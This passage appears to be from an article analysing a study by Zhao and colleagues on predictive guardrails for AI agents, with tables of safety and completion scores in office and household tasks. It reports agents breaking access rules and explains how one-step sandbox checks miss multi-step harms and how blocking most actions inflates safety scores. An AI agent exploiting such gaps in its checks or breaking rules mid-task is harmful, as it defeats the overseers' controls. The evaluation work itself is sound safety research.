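The second environment, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks. Here the table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

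| Agent | None | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.98 | 24.22 | 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.38 | 20.00 | 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.29 | 28.86 | 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.50 | 22.00 | 26.00 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that relying more heavily on predictions doesn't consistently make agents safer. This is true of the two environments combined, but binding predictions improved safety for all four agents in the office tasks. They also raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety score by 2.73 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash was the predictor and by 3.71 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was. Advisory predictions lowered Qwen's safety score with all three predictors.

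Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor in the household tasks, yet its safe completion rate was 5.5 points lower when it had the option, so the content of the predictions can't have caused the drop. Only two of the household differences for binding predictions were larger than that, an improvement of 12.6 points for Gemini and a loss of 7.1 for GLM.

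Agents often didn't use the advice well. In the office tasks, they consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%. In one case, an agent that had prepared a compliance report received a risk score of zero, then broke an access rule by filing the report.

Binding predictions also raised the average number of tokens per task, from about 135,000 to 850,000 in the office tasks (a factor of 6.31) and from about 45,000 to 141,000 in the household tasks (a factor of 3.15). Token use is a problem for lookahead more generally, because these guardrails made only one forecast per check and a deeper search could need many more. If an agent had three options at each later step, checking one action five steps ahead could take $1+3+9+27+81 = 121$ predictions. A guardrail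 could reserve such a search for actions that are hard to undo, but it would first need a way to identify them.

### Forecasts of later steps

To test the predictors separately, Zhao and colleagues gave seven language models the first part of recorded runs and asked them to predict whether a later action would be risky. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead in the office tasks, counting the current one, and up to three in the household tasks.

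Overall accuracy was often high even when the models missed many of the risks, which can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but detects none of the risky ones. For several models, the share of risky actions they detected fell sharply after the first step, though the drop was comparatively small for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments. Having the models predict each intermediate step didn't consistently help, perhaps because errors build up as they do in other learned models.

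These results count against guardrails that forecast what an agent will do, but a shield needs to determine whether the agent can still avoid a violation. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an internal report, drafts a summary and then publishes a version containing private data. Only the third action counts as risky. When the agent reads the report, a three-step forecast is correct only if it predicts that publication. A shield should still allow the reading, because the agent can remove the private data before publishing. The test therefore measures how well models predict an agent's later mistakes, and gives little information about whether they can recognise when a violation has become unavoidable.

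### Corrupted and verified predictions

Zhao and colleagues also changed the predictions in the binding arrangement to test whether the content of the predictions mattered. The table shows safety and completion scores on the office tasks for the three agents they tested this way.

| Predictions | Qwen: safety | Qwen: completion | GLM: safety | GLM: completion | Gemini: safety | Gemini: completion |
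|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.81 | 83.63 | 64.41 | 85.69 | 69.51 | 88.07 |
| Normal | 85.10 | 82.41 | 74.50 | 77.26 | 72.20 | 88.16 |
| Reversed | 90.13 | 13.67 | 87.37 | 19.77 | 100.00 | 4.70 |
| Verified in a sandbox | 84.71 | 78.30 | 73.77 | 78.59 | 82.38 | 89.70 |

In another version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text but kept the original verdict on whether the action was risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 88.56, while its completion score fell to 71.92. Both of Gemini's scores fell. They take results like Qwen's as evidence that the safety gains don't depend on agents understanding the predictions, but the guardrail could still use the verdict to block the right actions.

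Reversing the predictions also changed the verdicts, and safety scores rose for all three agents. The completion scores suggest that this happened because the agents did less. Most actions are harmless, so a reversed guardrail blocks most of what the agent tries to do. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, like the traffic-light controller that keeps both lights red. Measuring safety separately from completion can therefore reward inaction, and these scores don't show whether accurate predictions help.

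The sandbox test comes closest to eliminating prediction errors. Before each action, the program ran the action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the available safety rules. Violations still occurred later in the runs. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a failure to turn correct predictions into safe decisions, but violations would also be expected from a greedy shield with a perfect model. The sandbox executed only the proposed action, so deleting the backup would have passed the check because the records were still intact immediately afterwards. Some violations may also have escaped the available checks. The test shows that checking one step isn't enough, but it doesn't show what would happen if the sandbox ran several steps ahead.

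Better one-step information helped one of the agents. Gemini's safety score was about 10 points higher with the sandbox than with normal predictions, and its completion score rose slightly. Safety scores for Qwen and GLM did not improve.

A guardrail also needs a fallback that the agent can carry out, as one household case shows. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, which the simulator didn't allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor gave a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task, although leaving the kettle alone would have been safe. Bastani's shield, by contrast, proposes a fallback only after simulating it.
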